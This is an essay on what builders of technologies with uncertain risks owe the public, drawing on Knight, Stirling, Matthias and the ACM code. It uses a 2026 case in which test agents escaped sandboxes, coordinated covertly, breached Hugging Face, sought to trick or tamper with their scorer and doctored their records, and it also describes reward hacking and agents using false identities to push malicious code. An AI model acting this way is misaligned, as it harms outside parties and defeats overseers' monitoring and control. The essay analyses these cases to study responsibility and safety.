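# The responsibilities of scientists and engineers who deploy technologies with uncertain risks

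## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance, and why learning systems can fail in unknown ways

Deploying a system means putting it to real use, whether by the public or by staff of the organisation that built it. Scientists and engineers often have to decide whether to deploy a system before they know every way it can fail. The question of what they owe the public in that position arose with nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, spacecraft and ordinary software, and has arisen again with AI systems. A good answer has to start with what the builders do not know. An engineer who knows the odds of a failure can weigh them against the benefit and warn the people exposed to it, but neither is possible for a failure the engineer has never thought of, so the engineer must take care in some other way.

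### Knight's distinction and Stirling's table

Discussions of risk and uncertainty usually start with the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. On his account, measurement requires a group of similar cases. An insurer cannot predict which house will burn this year, but it can estimate from past fires how many in ten thousand will, and by pooling all ten thousand it turns an unpredictable loss into a steady cost. When a situation is so nearly unique that it belongs to no such group, nobody can work out the odds this way, and pooling does not help.

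Knight himself supplied part of the main objection to separating uncertainty from risk. He conceded that a person with a single decision to make turns his opinion into a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and treats it like any other odds. If people can always name a number, perhaps all uncertainty is just risk estimated from poor data. This seems right for one person gambling with his own money, but it works less well when other people bear the result, because they have no way to check the number. For example, Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies (Stirling 2010, *Keep it complex*). Many gave tiny error ranges or none at all, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Each study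 appeared to measure risk, but the spread suggests that much of what they measured was uncertainty.

Stirling's scheme adds a dimension to Knight's. According to *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, he asks how much people know about the possible outcomes and, separately, how much they know about the likelihood of each. Together, the two questions form a table with four cells.

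| | Good grounds for probabilities | Poor or no grounds for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes known and agreed** | Risk: a bridge of known design | Uncertainty: a new drug |
| **Outcomes disputed or unknown** | Ambiguity: a quarrel over what counts as harm | Ignorance: CFCs before the ozone hole |

Engineers know how a bridge of a familiar design can fail, and they can estimate how often from load tests and the long record of other bridges. Stirling accepts that probabilistic methods can work well in such cases, and his examples include airline safety and the spread of familiar diseases. With a new drug, doctors can usually list the harms it might cause, such as liver damage or a disturbed heartbeat, but they cannot say how often to expect them until a great many patients have taken it. Ambiguity can arise even when people agree on what will happen, because they may disagree about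 whether it is a benefit or a harm. If a crop that survives weedkiller leaves fewer weeds in the field, a farmer counts that as the benefit, while an ornithologist counts it as the damage because birds eat the weeds' seeds. More data on weeds will not settle their disagreement.

Manufacturers put CFCs into refrigerators and spray cans because the gases seemed inert and harmless. An early assessor could not have assigned even a low probability to ozone damage, because it was not among the outcomes being considered. Knight allowed for something like this when he mentioned, almost as an afterthought, events so unexpected that failing to foresee them can hardly be called an error of judgment.

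Papers differ on whether ignorance must be total. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness*, which applies Stirling's table to epidemics, uses the word only for outcomes that are wholly unknown. *Back to WHAT?*, on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, requires only that some outcomes be unidentified. The second definition is more useful in engineering, because builders nearly always know some failure modes. Adding "something else" to the list with a probability of five per cent may well be honest, but it does not help anyone decide which safeguard to build.

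An institution can also be ignorant of a possible harm that a few people already suspect. Stirling points out that dissenters first warned of the harm from CFCs when it was not recognised in formal assessments as a possible risk.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's methods, says assessors should expect most trouble of this sort in novel or complex problems. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling (2016) names artificial intelligence, gene editing and climate engineering among the fields where he expects radical uncertainties.

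### Why nobody can list the failures of a learning system

In a conventional program, somebody has written down what the machine should do, such as close a valve when the tank passes ninety degrees. A reviewer can read that instruction and ask what happens if the thermometer breaks. Conventional software still fails often, but reviewers can start looking for failures by reading the code. A learning system is software whose makers fit its behaviour to data or rewards instead of writing it out. They choose a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values, supply examples or a source of reward, and run a procedure that changes the values until the outputs score well. No single value corresponds to a rule about valves, and the makers find out what the system does mostly by running it.

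Developers cannot test a learning system on every possible input. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10,000^20, or 10^80, different strings of twenty words. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to try, and a system that works for hours with tools meets situations much longer than twenty words. A bridge also faces endlessly many possible loads, but engineers can infer from physics that a span that holds forty tonnes in the middle will also hold thirty-nine. Nobody has a comparable rule for language models, the learning systems behind chatbots, which may respond quite differently to two requests that a person would consider much the same. Passing one test is therefore weaker evidence about similar cases than it would be for a bridge, apart from the statistical question of how much any series of passed tests can prove.

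Training also rewards what the makers can measure, which is never quite what they want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls an old example in which a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. Recent cases are subtler. In one described in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and earned a reward, so training strengthened a habit its makers would have wanted to weaken. Makers cannot simply penalise every shortcut, because they often want the model to find clever ones.

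A learning system may also behave differently in a test than in real use. After the events of July 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise the computers around them during a security test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company gave the models the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. This suggests that the models behaved worse in the test than they would have in use, which is the less worrying kind of error, though the figure comes from the company that sells the product. Other tests could err in the opposite direction. A model may also detect signs of how its work will be scored and adapt its behaviour to them, so that its score partly reflects the design of the test.

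The makers of learning systems can still name some kinds of failure in advance, such as reward hacking, but they tend not to foresee how a failure will unfold or how large it will grow.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent (a language model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own) is given a program with a known weakness. It must retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it has broken in. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without open access to the internet.

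The agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, then used flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the alarm to the intrusion a day later.

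Strictly speaking, OpenAI had not deployed anything. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the harm to an outside company came from the testing that should come before deployment.

Several assumptions failed together. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it was sound. It had designed the network controls to block unauthorised traffic while letting agents fetch the packages they needed, and it expected the agents to work separately. It seems not to have considered what they would do when a task had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had a system that monitored the reasoning models write out before they act, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version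 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had a general method for producing the answers, but wrongly assumed in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, reports that the most common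 reason the agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

OpenAI's own account puts more weight on the search for solutions. The difference matters because a developer who blames the theft of answers will lock up the answers, which would probably have done little here. OpenAI set the dates for the outside study, and nearly all the records come from 7 July or later, so the study does not cover the earlier signs during training. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are best treated as approximate.

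Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had wrong when she joined the investigation, after OpenAI had published a first account. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that some were offshoots of a single one. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, or to make elaborate attempts to doctor their own records. She was a specialist and knew the failure had happened, yet she still misjudged what it involved, which is good evidence that nobody could have described it beforehand.

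It is not conclusive, though. OpenAI had studied reward hacking for years, and ExploitGym's makers had said that some tasks might be impossible. One reader of Cotra's essay asked why nobody had run the tests on a machine with no internet connection. OpenAI's technical report presents the incident as a rare confluence of events. But KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google during testing, all of which those companies disclosed within two months of OpenAI's announcement. That makes it hard to accept that escapes, at least, are rare. An escape from the sandbox probably belonged on any list of failure modes before July, but nobody seems to have listed cooperation among hundreds of agents working on separate tasks.

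### Who shares the decision

Deploying a system of this size involves decisions by many people. Researchers choose the data and the rewards. Engineers build the environment the model runs in, including the barriers. Managers set the schedule and decide whether work continues after a fault. The company decides what to release and how much to spend on safeguards, under pressure from funders who want a return. Regulators that have the power can demand evidence or refuse permission.

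The builders (the researchers and engineers, and the company that directs them) know most about the system. METR's staff could study the July events only because OpenAI let them onto its premises for six days and gave them the records. Builders are also likely to know first. In late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. Builders can also still change the design. They can alter the reward, close a route to the internet or pause, as OpenAI did with some of its training after the incident. Outsiders mostly encounter a technology after others have made these choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes engineering practice as working to standards over which society has only limited control.

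Knight thought that foresight about the technical side of production inevitably falls to the producer. He also noted the theory behind leaving it to producers in modern economies, which is that people foresee better when they will bear the results themselves, though he had some doubt about the facts. In July, Hugging Face bore a large part of the results.

Knowledge within an organisation may also fail to reach anyone who will act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the package service broke down a week later, the leaders who handled the failure did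 not realise that the message board existed or what it meant, and the security tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

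## Who is responsible for a harm that nobody foresaw

After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, people want to know who is to blame and who has to prevent another. Philosophers treat these as questions about two kinds of responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and possibly to blame, for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to bring something about or to prevent it. A person can have one without the other. An engineer who takes over a faulty system has a duty to repair it even if she did nothing to cause an earlier accident, while the engineer who built it may be to blame for the fault even though he has left the company and can no longer fix it.

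### When it is fair to blame someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John is to blame only if four conditions are met. He must have contributed to the injury, which he did. He must have done something wrong, which would not be the case if he was saving Mary from a bullet. He must have had control over his action, which he would have lacked if somebody had shoved him against the wall. And he must have known what he was doing, so he may have an excuse if he thought the button was a light switch.

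When a technology fails in a way nobody predicted, its makers can rarely deny that they contributed to the harm. They usually argue that they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent it.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines take away both. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if she could foresee it and control it.
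2. The people who make and operate a learning machine can neither foresee nor control what it does in use.
3. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias supports the premise about blame with ordinary objects. If a man uses a candle properly and still burns his house down, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because a user could not expect that. With a more complicated machine, the manufacturer hands control to the operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do, and responsibility goes with the control. Sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, people do not blame the technician, and society absorbs the loss.

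Matthias then imagines a rover that steers itself and learns which ground is easy to cross. It too falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that her method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gathered after landing. He makes the same point about lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. One lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will approach the shortest average waiting time in the long run, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors as it learns.

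Matthias did not think society could close the responsibility gap by giving up such machines, because people want medical diagnosis and traffic control that simpler programs cannot provide.

His premise about prediction is most convincing for machines that go on learning after delivery. If a system's behaviour does not change after release, its makers can test the version that people will use. This weakens the premise but does not refute it, because they cannot test the system in every situation.

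### What the makers could have known

Whether makers can foresee a harm depends on how precisely they have to describe it in advance. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, that learns to gallop to save its battery and then runs into a child. Nobody at Sony could have predicted the galloping, but anyone who sells a machine that runs around family homes can predict that it will sometimes run into children.

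Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must have foreseen a harm to be blamed for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that the person must have believed that kind of injury might follow, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. Both views become implausible if taken too far. Hardly anyone would be to blame if builders had to foresee an accident in detail, and anyone who builds anything would be to blame for whatever harm follows if they only had to foresee that something might go wrong.

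A workable test is whether the builder would have known from the description which precaution to take. "An agent may get out of the sandbox" passes because it suggests cutting the internet connection, while "The model may do something unexpected" suggests no particular precaution. By this test the escape in July was foreseeable, and a builder who had prevented it would have protected Hugging Face even without anticipating that the agents would cooperate.

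Matthias anticipates part of this reply in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer can predict the behaviour of its lifts statistically, but says that a statistical prediction does not rule out error and so does not settle who is responsible. This conclusion seems hasty, because people expect a bottling company to inspect its glass even though it cannot say which bottles will burst.

Matthias's premise about blame also needs qualifying, because ignorance does not always excuse. Suppose John threw away the booklet that explained the gym's equipment, or walked past a sign describing what the button did. Most philosophers would then say that he is to blame for his ignorance. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a step a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that what he does later is wrong.

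*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which American hospitals used software to decide which patients should get extra care. Its designers used patients' past medical costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. Nobody intended this, but comparing how ill Black and white patients were when the software gave them the same score would have revealed it. That is a reasonable check to make before software guides anyone's care.

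*Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) sets out two rival views of when failing to check is culpable. Volitionists hold that people are culpable only if they were aware that they ought to find out more, while attributionists hold that people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Suppose two developers omit the same safety test. One knows she should run it but skips it to meet a deadline, and the other never thinks of it. A volitionist can blame only the first, but an attributionist can also blame the second if she overlooked the test because she did not much care whether anyone got hurt.

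The volitionist view awkwardly implies that an engineering company could protect its staff from blame by hiring people who never think about safety. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy objects that the view rests on too narrow an idea of control, and proposes an account based on people's capacities. On such an account, blame depends on whether the developer was able to realise that the test was needed. This seems to fit engineers best, because their training is supposed to give them that ability.

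None of these views makes a developer culpable for missing a risk that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The philosophers van de Poel and Sand point out that some risks of new technologies may be impossible to know before they occur. CFC damage to the ozone layer may have been one of them.

### Choosing to use what one does not understand

A developer who cannot foresee a particular failure may still release a system knowing that it is unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the examples of a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission, where it kills civilians, and a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Neither could have foreseen the particular deaths, but it is fair to ask both to answer for their decisions.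 Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, where he says that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers.

This reply places the blame on the decision to take the risk rather than on the resulting harm. Two companies that release equally unpredictable systems for equally poor reasons are equally reckless, even if only one of the systems hurts anyone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure that the argument applies to developers, who often have little power over what their managers release.

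And the gamble may be justified. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that checks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its makers set it to flag every uncertain case, so it seldom misses a cancer but sometimes diagnoses cancer in healthy people, which is a serious harm. But if the makers are open about the false alarms, and the alternative is no diagnosis at all, it is hard to see what they did wrong. They should be ready to explain their decision even if they are not to blame for it.

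### Is there still a gap?

Matthias seems to be right that nobody is to blame when a developer made every reasonable inquiry, had good reasons to release a system, and could not have foreseen how it would do harm. How often this will happen and how much it matters remain in dispute.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that it need not matter much if nobody is culpable for a harm. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain the argument, bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. On this view, society can also accept this for harms caused by AI if the technology lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

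Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they think the comparison with bridges assumes what needs to be shown. Engineers have a settled idea of reasonable care for a bridge, while people are still arguing about what it would be for a learning system. A developer and the people her system harmed can therefore disagree in good faith about whether she did all that anyone could expect.

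The gap also matters for practical reasons. If builders can routinely escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat. Society can tolerate an occasional bridge collapse for which nobody is to blame, but it would be harder to accept if companies could say the same about a growing share of accidents in medicine and transport.

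Blame is only part of what may go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody is to blame for the harm. This is the gap Matthias described.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from those who exercise public power. Private contractors running welfare systems for some American states were unable or unwilling to explain the systems' mistakes.
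- **Active responsibility:** designers, managers or users do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or the will to carry it out. Engineers may not even be sure whether they are working as scientists, technicians or business people.

Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. A compensation fund may pay the victims of an accident without explaining what happened or making the next system safer. A technical explanation may come months too late for anyone to act on it.

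Matthias's argument does not remove active responsibility, which this section has called forward-looking responsibility. His two premises concern what makes it fair to blame someone afterwards. Even if both are true, builders may still have a duty to look for dangers and to limit the damage from those they miss.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose that designers ensure, before a system goes into use, that somebody can answer for it. At least one person involved in designing or using the system should understand what it can and cannot do, and should know that others may rightly hold them to account for its behaviour. OpenAI seems to have fallen short of this before the July break-in, because its leaders had not heard about the agents' message board.

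### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can also disappear when a large group does the work, with or without a learning system. Braham and van Hees's *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) credits Dennis Thompson with naming this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors later defined it as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold the group responsible for an outcome, but not any one member (*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that the difficulty arises because the people closest to a mishap are often not the people who made the important decisions.

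In a hypothetical case, a company builds software that analyzes chest scans overnight and puts the most urgent first for doctors to read.

A data engineer collects 200,000 scans to train the system. She leaves out the blurry ones because doctors often disagree about what they show, and she records the omission. A second engineer trains the system to give each scan an urgency score and a confidence score. He expects staff to check any scan with a low confidence score themselves. A tester tries the system on scans held back from the same collection. It finds 97 per cent of the urgent cases and rarely gives a low confidence score. A designer therefore leaves the confidence score off the screen, since doctors have complained about clutter. A hospital manager sees from the test results that the system finds more urgent cases than the hospital's tired night staff, so she ends their quick look through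 the scans.

The hospital uses a portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds, and it takes blurry pictures. The system has never processed pictures like these and puts them at the bottom of the list. A patient dies before a doctor reads his scan.

All five people contributed to the death, and each had a sensible reason for what they did. Any one of them could have prevented it by acting differently, but nobody had all the relevant knowledge. The data engineer knew the blurry scans were missing, and hospital staff knew their sickest patients produced them, but they worked for different organisations and never spoke.

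Braham and van Hees warn that people are too quick to conclude from cases like this that no individual is responsible. One could ask, for instance, whether the tester should have checked what kind of scanner the hospital used. If that was part of her job, she skipped a reasonable inquiry. If it was nobody's job, the next person to consider is the manager who divided up the work. The manager may also have had good reasons, so this approach will not always find someone responsible. But it does show that next time one person should be given the task of comparing the training data with the patients the hospital treats.

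Systems that learn from data can make it even harder to work out who is responsible for an unforeseen harm. A self-driving car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, several software companies, and the officials who set standards and regulate traffic. It may also learn from the journeys of thousands of other drivers. If it is also hard to tell why the car behaved as it did, investigators may struggle to find out who contributed to the harm.

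### Whom experts expect to act

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts who should deal with the dangers of AI. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor for 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons, on a scale from one to five.

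The experts' median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was four or five ("highly" or "primarily" responsible) for nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received fours and fives for most risks. Members of the public and other affected people generally received twos and threes, although the experts considered them and the users of AI the most vulnerable. One expert argued that assigning responsibility to affected people would misplace it, because they lack the power to reduce the risks. Others pointed out that developers make the design choices that everyone further down the line depends on.

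Saeri and colleagues asked who is responsible for addressing each risk, so the ratings mostly concern duties and do not show whom the experts would blame after an accident. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. An expert might give developers a five because they ought to act, because they have the skills, or because they cause the problem, and the rating does not show which. Still, the experts agreed most closely about who should carry primary responsibility and less about the actors in the middle of the scale.

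The study leaves open what each actor should do. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) addresses this question using the AI incidents of 2026. It assigns duties of prevention according to what each party controls, and keeps these duties separate from blame and legal liability. It borrows criminologists' distinction between people who can restrain an offender, people who manage the place where an offence happens and people who guard the target. In July, OpenAI would have filled the first two roles, since it ran both the agents and the package service they used as a meeting place. Hugging Face guarded the target. Keeping duties separate from blame is important because the scheme gives duties even to the victim.

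The division of duties also matters when no single company is in charge. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI were deliberately given internet access. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and some created false identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The developers had trained the models, the institute had set up the test, and the maintainer, who refused the code, was the last safeguard.

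Hilbert divides responsibility among the people who make decisions about a system. Some choose what it should optimise or what data to train it on. Others decide where to use it and what safeguards to add, and users decide what to ask of it. After release, someone must watch for harm and respond. Each party's share would depend on how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the result was.

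Hilbert's account is a useful answer to the claim that "the AI did it", because it shows that people made choices at every stage. But people can make a choice without being able to foresee the harm it causes, and Hilbert accepts that unforeseeable behaviour reduces responsibility. He also lists dividing liability among many parties as one of four problems that existing law does not fully solve.

### The "reasonable developer" in law

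Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, generally imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. In a negligence case, a court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. A developer can therefore be liable for a harm she never thought of if a reasonable developer would have thought of it.

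Mukherjee and Chang worry that a system's independence can shield the people behind it by obscuring what they intended and could foresee. They propose that courts examine the system itself for evidence about those people. Its safety features, for example, would help show how much care its developers took.

Victims do not always have to prove carelessness. Under product liability, American courts have long held manufacturers responsible for the foreseeable risks of what they sell, and Hilbert reports that at least one court has treated an entire AI chatbot as a product. Some lawyers have also proposed schemes to compensate people harmed by AI without proof of fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such schemes could draw attention away from prevention, and that a rich company may pay and carry on.

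Negligence law also has to settle who decides what is reasonable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a trend in cases against doctors away from relying only on expert medical opinion, because a profession's view of good practice can be biased or serve its own members. The same issue arises with AI, because developers know the most about their systems and a judge might accept whatever most of them consider normal practice. If judges instead follow the medical trend, a developer who did what every other company was doing may still be found negligent.

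## What professional codes and licences require when risks are unknown

Courts often look to the engineering profession to decide what a reasonable engineer would have done. Professions write codes of conduct, and some can bar members from practising for breaking the code. Several codes apply to people who build AI systems, and one has a clause on systems whose risks nobody can predict.

### Is AI research a profession?

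A profession usually differs from other skilled work in four ways. Its members have expert knowledge that takes years to acquire, the public has to trust them because it cannot check what they do, entry is controlled, and members who fall short can be punished or expelled.

AI researchers have expert knowledge of how to train a learning system, but they cannot predict its failures as well as a structural engineer can predict a bridge's. They hold the public's trust, at least in the sense that people rely on their systems without being able to inspect them. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, computing professionals are in a position of trust and owe the public objective evaluations (ACM, 2018).

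A person can train and release a language model without a licence, a degree or membership of any professional society. By contrast, an American engineer who designs a public bridge needs a state licence, and the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires members to obey state registration laws.

Discipline under the ACM's code is weak. An ACM committee rules on complaints of violations, and according to Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, an early draft of the 2018 code kept loss of membership as a possible penalty. But an AI researcher who loses ACM membership can keep working, whereas an engineer who loses a licence can no longer legally approve plans for a bridge.

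### Three codes compared

The NSPE code covers engineers of all kinds. IEEE, a large international society, began with electrical and electronics engineers and now has many members in computing.

| | NSPE | IEEE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First priority** | Public safety, health and welfare | Public safety, health and welfare | The public good |
| **On seeing a danger** | If overruled when life or property is at risk, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment | Report signs of risk; if leaders do not act, whistleblowing may be necessary |
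| **On lacking expertise** | Do not take the work | Take it only after fully disclosing one's limitations | Tell the employer or client, who may allow time to learn |
| **On risks nobody can predict** | No specific clause | No specific clause | Reassess often, or do not deploy |

The duties to report danger help only when an engineer has noticed a possible danger. An engineer at a CFC factory in 1950 could have fulfilled all three without mentioning the ozone layer, because no one yet knew that CFCs could damage it.

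Under the NSPE code, engineers may approve only documents that meet the applicable technical standards. If a client insists on less, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw. This works well for bridges, because the standards incorporate lessons from earlier collapses. A new kind of learning system may have no adequate standard, and an engineer could then conclude either that she may approve nothing or that the rule does not apply. The ACM code partly fills this gap. When a system is becoming part of society's infrastructure and no suitable standard of care exists, computing professionals have a duty to ensure that one is developed.

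The rules on competence are also hard to apply when risks are unknown. If competence includes being able to predict how one's product will behave, perhaps nobody is competent to build a large language model. The IEEE rule is the easiest to apply here because it lets engineers go ahead after disclosing what they cannot do. IEEE members also promise to be honest and realistic in estimates based on the available data. For a learning system, that should mean telling people which situations the tests left out as well as how many tests the system passed.

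### Principle 2.5 of the ACM code

Under Principle 2.5 of the ACM code, which covers the evaluation of computer systems, makers of machine learning systems should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce risks. If a system's future risks "cannot be reliably predicted", its makers should either reassess them frequently as the system "evolves in use" or not deploy it. They must also report any issue that might result in major risk.

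ACM (2017) published the second and third drafts side by side, and their differences help explain the final code's wording. The second draft referred to risks that "are unpredictable", so a developer could have escaped it by producing any prediction at all. Under the third draft and the final code, the prediction has to be reliable. The second draft also called for reassessment as the system "develops", which a company might have taken to end on release day. The third draft called for reassessment while the system is in use. Both drafts called for extraordinary care with "self-changing systems", which the final code changed to "machine learning systems". This change matters because many language models do not alter themselves after release.

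#### What counts as a reliable prediction

The code does not define "reliably predicted". The phrase cannot mean foreseeing every fault, because no software would meet that standard, and the code elsewhere tells professionals to expect software errors and unanticipated operating conditions.

A more sensible test is the one people apply to weather forecasters, who are reliable if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which they give a 30 per cent chance of rain. A developer would have to state in advance which harms might follow a release and how likely each one is, and the record of earlier releases would have to show that such forecasts are roughly accurate. Engineers have something close to this record for bridges of familiar design, but AI companies have released far fewer models, and each differs from the last in important ways. A system passes this test only if it belongs in the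 cell for risk in Stirling's table, and the clause applies if it belongs under uncertainty or ignorance.

#### What reassessment involves

Principle 2.5 sets no timetable or method and does not assign the work to anyone. Other parts of the ACM code suggest some of what the work involves, such as professional review at all stages, monitoring after release and continual attention to how society uses a system. In practice, somebody has to record what the system does and compare it with what its makers expected, and somebody needs the authority to restrict or withdraw it. In June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents' message board, but the staff on call let the run continue.

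How often a "frequent" review should happen depends on how much people use the system. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million requests a day and gives dangerous advice once in ten million. That makes ten dangerous answers a day, or about 300 between monthly reviews. A hospital program with the same failure rate that reads 100 scans a day would make such a mistake about once every 270 years on average. A yearly review might be enough for the hospital, at least for this fault, but would be far too infrequent for the chatbot.

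Reassessment also works only if the makers can still act on what they find. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. But if it publishes the model's weights, the values set during training that produce the model's behaviour, anyone can keep a copy and the company cannot recall them. The company could follow the clause and keep reassessing the risk, but it would have little power to reduce it. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* includes two guidelines that would help: makers should provide a way to halt a project or recall a product that proves too harmful, and they should avoid projects that may do irreversible harm.

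#### Applying the clause to a general-purpose model

A present-day general-purpose model almost certainly falls under the clause, so its makers must either reassess it frequently or not deploy it.

Read literally, this requirement is quite weak. A company can meet it by monitoring how people use its model and retesting the model every few weeks, and the clause sets no level of danger at which the company must stop. The clause also does not clearly cover the July break-in, which happened during testing, although the requirement to take extraordinary care would still have applied.

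A stricter reading seems closer to what the drafters wanted. The code's preamble describes the public good as the paramount consideration and states that several principles may apply to one decision. Another principle obliges those responsible for an unintended harm to undo or reduce it as far as they can. Together, these provisions suggest that reassessment justifies deployment only if it can catch a problem before the damage becomes serious. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) gives a similar interpretation, reporting that companies should keep some products off the market if they cannot reduce the ill effects.

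Under the stricter reading, a cautious developer might withhold a diagnostic program that would save many more patients than it harmed, because nobody can promise to catch every serious problem in time. Principle 2.5 does not mention benefits, and it applies the same words to a program that recommends films and to one that controls a power station. The preamble states that the code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", and here a developer has to judge how much harm is at stake.

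### Does reading a code change what developers do?

Even a well-drafted clause does little if developers ignore it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code influenced 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals, most of them over 40. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others were told that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text.

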